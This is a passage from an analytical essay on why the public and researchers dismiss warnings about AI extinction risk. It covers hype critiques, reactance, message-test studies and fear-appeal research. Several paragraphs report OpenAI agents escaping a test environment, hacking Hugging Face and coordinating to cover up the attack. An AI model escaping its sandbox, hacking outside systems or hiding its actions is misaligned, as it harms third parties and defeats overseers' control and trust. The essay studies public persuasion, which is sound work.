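2. Investors and customers will go along with this only if they think the technology is extraordinarily powerful.
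3. A technology that could kill everyone would be extraordinarily powerful.
4. So warnings of extinction help to sell AI.

Serazio, a professor of communication, says this holds whether the selling is "intentional or not", and accepts that the risks can be real. Seymour calls the same thing "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* makes a similar case from the right, based on the money at stake when an AI company goes public.

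In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect magazine, Philip Ball is more concerned with authority than with sales. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand. Journalists then assume that the people making AI know best whether it will kill us, and few ask what their expertise covers. Ball says his real objection is to this framing, not to anyone's probability estimates.

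Natasha Lennard, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026), thinks speculating about what the executives believe is a waste of time. In her view, talk of extinction is convenient for them whatever they believe, because it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. She finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

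Critics also accuse companies of using the warnings to get favourable regulation. Rules about hypothetical future systems leave today's products alone, and large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin small rivals. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was using the language of existential risk. But ChatGPT had come out in between, which might have led officials to revise their lists without any lobbying.

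In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Their opposition doesn't fit well with the charge that they wanted such rules, although it also gives some reason to doubt how worried OpenAI's leaders were about AI risk.

### Whether fear sells

Warnings about AI may impress investors and repel customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive is known for his warnings, raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Nobody knows how much it would have raised without the warnings. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called such warnings "part fundraising" and probably a little ego, while the consultant Paul Keary said some executives thought the warnings reflected genuine concern.

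OpenAI did not act as if frightening people was good for business. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was asking people to tone down their messages about AI, after an NBC News poll found that 26% of voters viewed the technology positively and 46% negatively. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), Sam Altman called Amodei's talk of an employment crisis "fear-based marketing" and said that doomerism hadn't helped. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so his opinion of its motives also deserves some skepticism. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings.

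The commercial motive also gives more reason to doubt some of the safety argument's four premises than others. A company gains when people believe its systems will soon outperform humans, so its claims about capability deserve the most suspicion. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reported that many researchers saw company leaders' talk of imminent human-level AI as marketing spin. But a company has little to gain from saying that its product may pursue the wrong goals and resist correction.

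### Warnings from before and after the companies

People were worried about AI before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic existed, which refutes some people's belief that AI executives invented the danger. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity, which mentions the possible "physical extinction of the human race". In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, recalls that when she went to stay with people worried about AI in 2009, about twenty of them lived in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

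The fear helped to create OpenAI. Seymour writes that its founders justified starting the company in 2015 partly by the danger of leaving AI to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. This doesn't refute Serazio's argument, because a company can profit just as easily from a fear that already existed.

Resignations are stronger evidence of sincerity, since the speaker usually gives something up. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several before Coxon's. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 amid disputes over safety, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". In the week after Coxon's posts, two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, announced that they were leaving for METR, an AI safety organisation, according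 to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026).

Former employees may still have a personal interest, since they may keep shares and a dramatic exit can bring fame. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and Coxon's, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew many times that number. Lichtenberg warns against treating such numbers as evidence of credibility, since people repeat claims partly because others are repeating them, whether the claims are true or false.

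A sincere warning can still help sales. A company that makes burglar alarms profits from reports of burglary, even accurate ones. That profit gives listeners a reason to check the crime figures, and once they have checked, they can judge the warning without knowing who profits from it.

### The pattern of apocalyptic religion

To some listeners, AI warnings sound like a sermon in which a few people know the end is near and everyone else must change course. Lennard calls the warnings "millenarian narratives", or stories about the approaching end of the present age. She hears theological overtones in the idea of a threshold that leads to either total destruction or salvation.

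The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to a related movement. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, define it by four beliefs:

- The world divides into mind and body, and likewise into machine and biology.
- People are alienated because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die.
- A glorious new world of computation will overcome this.
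- Humans will live in that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Geraci derived this from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions of salvation by machine he thinks take their structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation. The safety argument rests on the same expectation of vastly superior AI but on none of the four beliefs, and its conclusion is that people should prevent the event instead of waiting for it. Geraci's description fits some safety advocates better than it fits their argument, since many of them also hope for a transformed humanity if AI goes well.

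The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize AI safety advocates themselves. They coined "TESCREAL" for a cluster of Silicon Valley beliefs and communities that includes transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four involve remaking humanity, creating superhuman minds and settling space. Rationalism is the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, effective altruism uses evidence to try to do the most good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. Torres calls the cluster "a new, secular religion" that atheists invented to supply the meaning and hope they had lost. Torres also fears that people promised paradise will sacrifice those alive today to reach it.

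Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, accepts that people in these circles share assumptions that outsiders would question, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan denies that people who hold one of the beliefs must hold the rest, since many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both count as TESCREAL, yet Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen regards delay as deadly. Brennan adds that a great many movements would count as religions if hoping to build a better world together were enough to make a group one.

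According to Brennan, the real disagreement is factual. Someone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whether or not they hold a theory about future generations. Torres's own position supports this. Torres rejects the whole TESCREAL outlook but still wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and expects advanced technology to end in global catastrophe if development continues at its current rate.

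The comparison with religion justifies some caution about treating the number of people who agree as evidence. If a thousand members of one community learned the argument from each other, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a thousand people who reached it separately. It is also fair to distrust a group that keeps moving its date for the end of the world and never asks why it was wrong. But an apocalypse in the original sense is an account of a divine revelation, as Geraci and Robinson note. Nobody else can check a revelation, so they have to rely on the prophet, whereas they can check an argument from premises themselves.

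### Condescension and reactance

A condescending argument about AI also implies that the speaker ranks above the listener. Van Meurs, Oude Groeniger and colleagues (2022), in *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, describe patronizing language as conveying a sense of superiority while the speaker tries to be helpful, as in "Everyone should know this". Agreeing may seem like accepting the lower rank, which a listener can avoid by rejecting the message.

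The psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, from 1966, explains how pressure can produce rejection. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes it as a causal sequence, which runs as follows:

1. People believe they are free to choose what to do or think.
2. Something threatens that freedom, such as an attempt to persuade them.
3. They feel reactance, an urge to get the freedom back, often with anger.
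4. They restore it by rejecting the message, doing the opposite or, as *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* adds, running down its source.

Reactance theory predicts that people will resist forceful wording more than gentle wording. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* reports that research on health messages supports this, since people find "you must" more threatening than "you could" or "consider". The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* identifies the young and people with a strong need for independence as especially prone to reactance.

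The theory implies that resistance to AI safety arguments should depend on what the listener stands to lose. A demand to halt AI research threatens a machine-learning researcher's freedom to do her job but hardly restricts a retired teacher. Researchers should therefore react more strongly to it, although they may also have better objections.

Mild condescension may do little harm. Van Meurs and colleagues gave a random sample of 1,947 Dutch people one of three versions of some advice about sugary drinks: a basic text, one that stressed its institutional sources, and one that stressed them in patronizing language. The patronizing version produced reactance on only one of seven measures of how people received the advice. The phrases were gentle, though, and the advice was familiar. Earlier organ donation experiments used much harsher language, including "Stop the denial!" and a remark about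 what "a reasonable person" would do, and readers felt their freedom threatened. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about a "bitter pill" is probably between the two in harshness.

A speaker's condescension can be a clue that they have stopped listening to objections and may have missed a good one, as Collier suspected of Yudkowsky and Soares. Being annoyed at the speaker is not evidence about AI, but a listener can look for the objection the speaker may have missed.

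### Outsiders and standing

AI researchers instead dismissed early warnings because the people giving them did not work in AI. Krueger knew the arguments before he entered the field and assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years among them, he concluded in New Scientist that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and were working on narrower problems, such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers called them ignorant, though in Krueger's experience many researchers did not know the arguments either. Field's survey later found the same unfamiliarity.

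Krueger gives examples in *Diary of a Doomer*, his multi-part 2026 memoir. Researchers dismissed Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". They could not say that of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had co-written the leading AI textbook and had begun speaking about the danger in 2013, so Krueger's colleagues dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that preceded machine learning. Yoshua Bengio, then one of Krueger's supervisors in Montreal, thought people worried because they read too much science fiction. A debate on their research group's mailing list ran to 66 replies. Krueger also remembers Bengio objecting that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. Bengio later became a prominent advocate of taking the risk seriously.

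These are the recollections of one participant who has spent his career in these arguments, so he may remember his opponents' weaker points best. The treatment of Russell is still revealing, because people seem to have raised the standard for being an insider as soon as an insider gave the warning.

Expertise matters for some of the premises. In 2014 a philosopher's guess about how soon neural networks would reach human ability deserved less weight than a specialist's. But whether a system with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off is a question about reasoning, which a philosopher can judge at least as well as a specialist. Experts' silence is informative only if they have looked into the matter. When Krueger began his master's degree in 2013, he thought that the experts might have good answers, might welcome humanity being replaced or might never have considered the question.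 He found that most "hadn't really thought about it".

A listener who distrusts outsiders for knowing too little and insiders for having a stake in AI would have to dismiss nearly everyone who could speak about its risks. Such a listener should at least give more weight to people who fit neither description, such as Russell and Bengio, who work at universities, and Hinton, who has left Google. They may not all be right, but neither ignorance nor self-interest explains why they are worried.

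### Testimony and argument

An ad hominem is an attack on the speaker instead of the claim. Barnes and colleagues note that it is a fallacy when the speaker's character is irrelevant, but that misconduct or a conflict of interest can be relevant to what a scientist reports. Their relevance depends on whether the listener is relying on the speaker's word.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is testimony, and so is Coxon's report of what his colleagues privately fear. Doubts about either man's honesty or judgment make his statement weaker evidence. But anyone can check the reasoning behind the correction premise, that a system can't finish its task if it is off, and that reasoning would be just as good or bad if the person stating it owned a large stake in Anthropic.

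Much evidence falls between the two, and suspicion can then help readers decide what to check. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers distrusted a survey of 2,778 AI experts because AI Impacts, which ran it, had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism. The funding is a good reason to examine the wording of the questions and who chose to answer, but a poor reason to throw out the answers, since they came from the experts.

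The same applies to reports of dangerous behaviour by AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. A cynic could take this for an advertisement. According to Futrelle, however, outside researchers then published a 91-page report finding that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up. The researchers were not fully independent, because OpenAI had invited them, but the agents had left tens of thousands of messages as evidence.

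Seymour's article contains both kinds of criticism. He calls the warnings a sales pitch, which doesn't address any of the four premises. He also argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, and that people who warn about AI mistake a regular pattern in its outputs for a cause that could generate further goals, such as self-preservation. This argument disputes the goals premise, whether or not AI companies have a commercial motive. An advocate has to answer it by showing that a system can plan and act towards an end without having an inner life, as a chess program does when it sacrifices a piece to win.

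## What message tests show

In a message test, researchers give people a warning about AI and then measure what they believe or would do about it. In most tests since 2023, warnings of extinction made people slightly more worried. Very few tests changed only the tone of a warning, so the tests as a whole can't settle whether condescension or alarm puts listeners off.

### How far warnings move people

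*Paper Summary* (2023) describes an early test by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of existential risks. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch adults a news article or video about the threat from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did. But the test had no control group. People who answer the same question before and after a warning can guess which way the researchers expect their answers to change, and some will answer accordingly.

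In 2024 AI Impacts ran an informal poll of about 570 Americans and found a much smaller effect. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave a second estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect, a gap this wide between increases and decreases would still occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

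One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It had the same introduction as the others, about AI threatening humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, but it was also the third worst at raising their estimates. Some may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Either way, the "compelling" ratings were a poor measure of whether an argument had changed anyone's mind.

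People who lowered their estimates weren't necessarily resisting the message. The argument from expert opinion did worst, but it implied that experts put the risk at around 5%. Respondents had started from an average of 24%, so anyone who trusted the experts had a reason to lower their estimate. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. With about 45 people for each argument, the poll is too small to rank the arguments reliably. Respondents also gave lower estimates when they chose from a set of ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

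*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a live argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

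People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 raised them, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, though two people are too few to establish a trend.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Their median answer before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, and one of the study's two researchers gave the talk. People put off by the book's title or tone presumably stayed home, so the event can't show how many people a blunt message drives away.

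*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) gives the best evidence that warnings change beliefs. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third.

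These shifts are small, but random assignment makes it likely that the headlines caused them. If extinction warnings mostly provoked ridicule, the ratings should have fallen. But Hoes and Gilardi paid their participants, while in everyday life someone who finds such a headline silly can scroll past it.

### Extinction compared with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This is different from asking whether they believed the messages. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

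Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which also did well, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The theme of a message mattered more than its persuasive tactic, such as stressing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story.

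A forced choice of this kind ranks the messages against one another but doesn't measure how persuasive any of them is. Even if all 18 had persuaded most people to sign a petition, one theme would still have come last. The test also measured what people said would move them, not what they did. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The team collected the answers in October 2025, before the news coverage of September 2026 made extinction a more familiar subject.

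Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages:

- Terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, and so minimise or reject the message.
- Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying, which makes rapid AI progress seem unrealistic.
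- The self-reference effect, the finding that people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives.

They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. Their own results also fit the first explanation badly, because people were willing to think about death when they could picture how it might happen. The theme of weapons of mass destruction beat three others, even though it is also a reminder of death. When focus group participants talked about children, they repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

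The self-reference effect is a better explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. Many viewers had lived through the Second World War, and the others had learned about Hiroshima in school. An AI takeover has no such precedent. On this account, extinction messages do badly because they are abstract, and their tone matters little.

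Hoes and Gilardi tested critics' charge that extinction warnings distract from existing harms, and found no consistent evidence that they do. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and indistinguishable from zero. All groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

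This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because their complaint is partly about institutions. A legislature has limited days for hearings and a newspaper has limited space on its front page, even if a reader's concern has no such limit.

### What research on fear predicts

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for more than seventy years, mostly in public health. A fear appeal presents a serious threat and recommends a way to avoid it, as anti-smoking campaigns do with pictures of damaged lungs. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953, all of which would look like reflexive resistance. People may stop paying attention, they may become hostile to the communicator and reject the arguments, or they may avoid the subject by forgetting the message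 or playing down the threat.

The extended parallel process model, one of the most widely used theories in this field, predicts when such reactions occur. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains it, the outcome depends on two judgments:

1. How serious is the threat?
2. Is there a remedy that works, and can I carry it out?

People who see a serious threat try to control the danger if they also see a workable remedy, for example by getting vaccinated. If they see no workable remedy, they try to control their fear instead, for example by rejecting the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* adds that fear control can work through reactance.

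A warning about superintelligence gives people little they can do about the danger. Someone who is afraid of a disease can see a doctor, but no individual can stop a company from training a dangerous AI, and a petition may seem pointless. The model therefore predicts that if a warning offers no credible remedy, people will dismiss it more as it becomes more frightening. It also predicts that a speaker who calls disaster inevitable will do worse than one who describes the same danger and explains how a government could prevent it.

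Kendall-Taylor (2026), in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, makes a similar criticism of US senators who say that Congress can't keep up with AI. Kendall-Taylor, who heads the FrameWorks Institute, a communications research organisation, argues that talk of an unstoppable technology weakens demand for regulation. The institute's message tests were on a different subject, how AI works and how it can be biased. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people, most of whom took part in survey experiments. The results may not be a good guide to messages about extinction, since a biased lending program is a much less frightening threat.

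Scholars disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back decades and notes that health organisations take opposite sides. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects, stronger on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Tests of messages about AI follow the same pattern so far, with small changes in belief and almost no evidence about action.

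None of the AI message tests described here varied the remedy while keeping the threat the same, so the model's main prediction remains untested for extinction warnings.

### The dial tests of July and August 2026

The research firm Engagious came closest to finding out why people dismiss catastrophic risk. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, to show which passages persuade them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

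Engagious expected a script to work best if it began with problems people already cared about, such as jobs and harm to children, then used the credibility it had gained to introduce catastrophic risks, and ended with regulation. In the first round, the argument for taking catastrophe seriously relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

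Both groups nevertheless supported the policies in the script, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were:

- government testing of AI systems for risks
- a duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

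For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had disclosed this "unprecedented cyber incident" a week before the first round (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The script told the story in simple terms, including how the models escaped their test environment. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing the future risks as implausible fearmongering.

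The incident is a likely explanation for the change, but Engagious had altered several other parts of the script at the same time:

- It dropped the three executives, whom conservatives may have distrusted.
- It openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood.
- It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing". The first had done badly because people who used AI did not think it was making them dumber.

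Any of these changes could have helped. Dropping a distrusted speaker might improve a message even if nothing replaced him. Admitting the likeness to a film might disarm listeners who would otherwise object to it. Engagious could have separated the effects of the three main changes by writing eight versions of the script, one for each combination of including or omitting the executives, the incident and the admission, and assigning people to them at random. The published summary gives no dial scores or number of participants, so nobody can tell from it how large the improvement was or how much of it was due to chance.

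The second round still casts some doubt on the idea that a resemblance to films makes people dismiss a warning. Participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*, yet they found the risk more plausible than the July groups had. Kendall-Taylor worries that comparing the Hugging Face agents to characters from *Terminator 2* leads people to think about punishing the machines instead of regulating the companies. In the August groups, however, liberals were receptive to the proposed rules and conservatives grudgingly accepted them.

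The conservatives' doubts in July may not have been reflexive either. An executive's warning is testimony, and listeners had reasons to discount it. A system that escaped its test environment is direct evidence for part of the safety argument, because it acted outside the limits its makers had set. People who reject the warning but accept the escape as evidence are responding to the quality of the evidence. The incident supports the goals and correction premises more than the other two, because one hack doesn't show that AI will surpass humans in general or that the result would be a catastrophe.

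Participants were also sceptical of large optimistic claims about AI. When Engagious tested an optimistic script, people did not believe many of its promises about health, long life, food and the economy. Nor did they accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. People may therefore distrust dramatic predictions about AI in general, not only predictions of doom.

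Listeners still had doubts about the remedy. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some of the men feared the United States would restrain itself while China did not. Some liberals thought companies would ignore the rules or officials would enforce them badly. In the fear model's terms, these listeners had accepted a threat but were unsure the proposed response would work.

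### Tests of wording and speakers

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing style alone. Anthropomorphic language describes AI in human terms, and critics say it feeds hype. Hou and colleagues took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch, and edited each into two versions with the same substance. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

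Participants read seven or eight pages and, before and after, answered questions about subjects such as loss of human control, the replacement of workers and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues analysed answers from 718 people who read these packets, after excluding those who did badly on a reading test. They compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, "no difference" was the better fit on 12 of 13 measures, and the other was inconclusive.

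Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, the concern closest to the safety argument. This part of the experiment compared people only with their own earlier answers, and the questions about control were different the second time.

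Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than style. That is reasonable for the style they tested, but readers may not notice whether a text says a model "thinks" or "exhibits patterns", whereas they do notice when a writer insults them. All four edited packets also explained the technology neutrally, with no alarming conclusion for readers to resist. A single reading can't show the effect of hearing such language for years.

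In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI without saying who had written them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI developers should cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Only 32% agreed with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed.

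Hiding the names prevented people from simply siding with their own party or church. But nobody saw the same quotations with the names attached, so the survey didn't measure how much difference the speaker makes. The quotations also differed in both content and tone. Hawley's was angry, for example, while Leo's was solemn. None warned of extinction.

### The missing experiment on tone

| Test | What varied | What the design held fixed or hid |
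|---|---|---|
| *Paper Summary* | Content, speaker, tone and medium | Questions before and after |
| AI Impacts | Argument | Questions before and after |
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing, as everyone attended one event | Questions before and after |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Type of risk or benefit | Writing style |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme and persuasive tactic | Approximate length |
| Engagious | Speakers, evidence, film references and one argument | General order of the script |
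| Hou and colleagues | Human-like wording | Substance |
| Toscano and Stone | Content and tone | Speaker's name, which was hidden |

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all their headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. That was right for their question, but a test of tone would have to keep the content the same and vary the tone.

Research on health advice offers a model for testing tone. *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* reports an experiment in which 242 people read online advice in neutral or positive language, written by either a scientist or a lobbyist. On average, readers rated the credibility of the neutral version 3.75 out of 7 and the positive version 3.24. The effect did not detectably depend on the author's profession. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*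 cites other work in which readers trusted everyday words more than technical ones and were more accepting of tentative wording. However, tentative wording can change the claim as well as the tone, since "is presumably similar" is a weaker claim than "is similar".

An experiment on AI warnings could work as follows:

1. Researchers write one short argument with the four premises, a probability and a proposed remedy.
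2. They produce neutral, condescending, alarmed and cheerful versions. Independent readers check that all four make the same claims with the same confidence.
3. They assign each participant at random to one version and one of two speakers, such as an AI executive and a university computer scientist. A control group reads about something else.
4. Participants may stop reading whenever they like, and the researchers record where they stop.
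5. Participants rate the speaker, the likelihood of each premise and the likelihood of the conclusion, and name any premise they reject.
6. They answer the same questions again a few weeks later.

The sample would have to be large. A common rule of thumb is that comparing two groups takes about 16 ÷ d² people in each, where d is the expected difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. Detecting the health experiment's difference of about 0.43 standard deviations would take roughly 90 people per version. If tone changes belief in AI risk by only 0.1 standard deviations, each of the four versions needs 1,600 people, or 6,400 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that across their three experiments.

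Letting people stop reading early would help distinguish two ways that tone could do harm. If readers of the condescending version stopped after the first paragraph, they would have rejected the argument before reaching most of its premises, as reflexive resistance implies. If they finished it but rated the premises as less likely than readers of the neutral version did, the tone would have changed how they judged the same reasons. If either effect appeared only when the argument came from the executive, the cause would probably be what readers inferred about him.

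The experiment should also include a separate group of machine-learning researchers, since reactance theory predicts that they would resist most and a test on the public alone could miss them.

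## Why superior machines seem to diminish human achievement

A listener who trusts the speaker and doesn't mind the tone may still hate what a warning about superintelligence implies about people. Turing (1950), the British mathematician who helped found computer science, described this reaction in a paper on whether machines can think. He called it the "Heads in the Sand" objection, according to which the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", so we should "hope and believe that they cannot do so".

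Turing thought that most people who consider whether machines can think are influenced by a wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, though they seldom say so openly. They would most like to learn that humans are necessarily superior, because then humans could not lose their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be "quite strong in intellectual people", who value thinking more highly than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

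The objection that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful fails, since dreadful things do happen. Turing did not think it substantial enough to need refuting. He recommended consolation instead and suggested, presumably as a joke, that people look for it in the transmigration of souls. Advocates of AI safety also expect dreadful consequences, but they conclude that people should take precautions, which would be pointless if machines could never think well enough to be dangerous.

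Turing's remark about intellectuals was a guess, and he had a second explanation for people's doubts that doesn't involve pride. Many people told him that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were mostly generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, all of them ugly and useless for any purpose but the one they were built for. They generalised too quickly, but from evidence. A survey that found professors doubting machine intelligence would fit either explanation.

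### Blows to human self-love

Sigmund Freud had already described wounded pride as an obstacle to science. In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1920; first published in German in 1917) argued that research had injured humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus dealt the cosmological blow by showing that the earth is not at the centre of the universe, and Darwin dealt the biological one by showing that humans descend from animals. Freud credited his own theory with the psychological blow, because it taught that much of mental life is unconscious and that the ego is therefore "not master in its own house".

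Freud said that people resisted psychoanalysis for "affective" reasons, meaning that it put them off before they had understood it. This let him treat his critics' disbelief as a symptom. Psychologists have since rejected much of his theory for lack of evidence, so his critics may have had better reasons than he allowed.

He also noticed that philosophers such as Schopenhauer had made similar claims about the unconscious without arousing the same hostility. He thought this was because their claims were abstract, while psychoanalysis confronted each person with his own mind. If the same is true of AI, people would probably be more bothered by a program that does their own job than by a general forecast of superintelligence.

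The historian Bruce Mazlish added machines to the list in his 1993 book *The Fourth Discontinuity*. According to the Publishers Weekly review, the title refers to the separation people make in their minds between themselves and the machines they create. Mazlish thought that people differ from machines only in degree, and that the separation would soon end. In his account, according to Kirkus Reviews, each earlier shock made people give up another claim to uniqueness, though the Kirkus reviewer ultimately found the book unconvincing.

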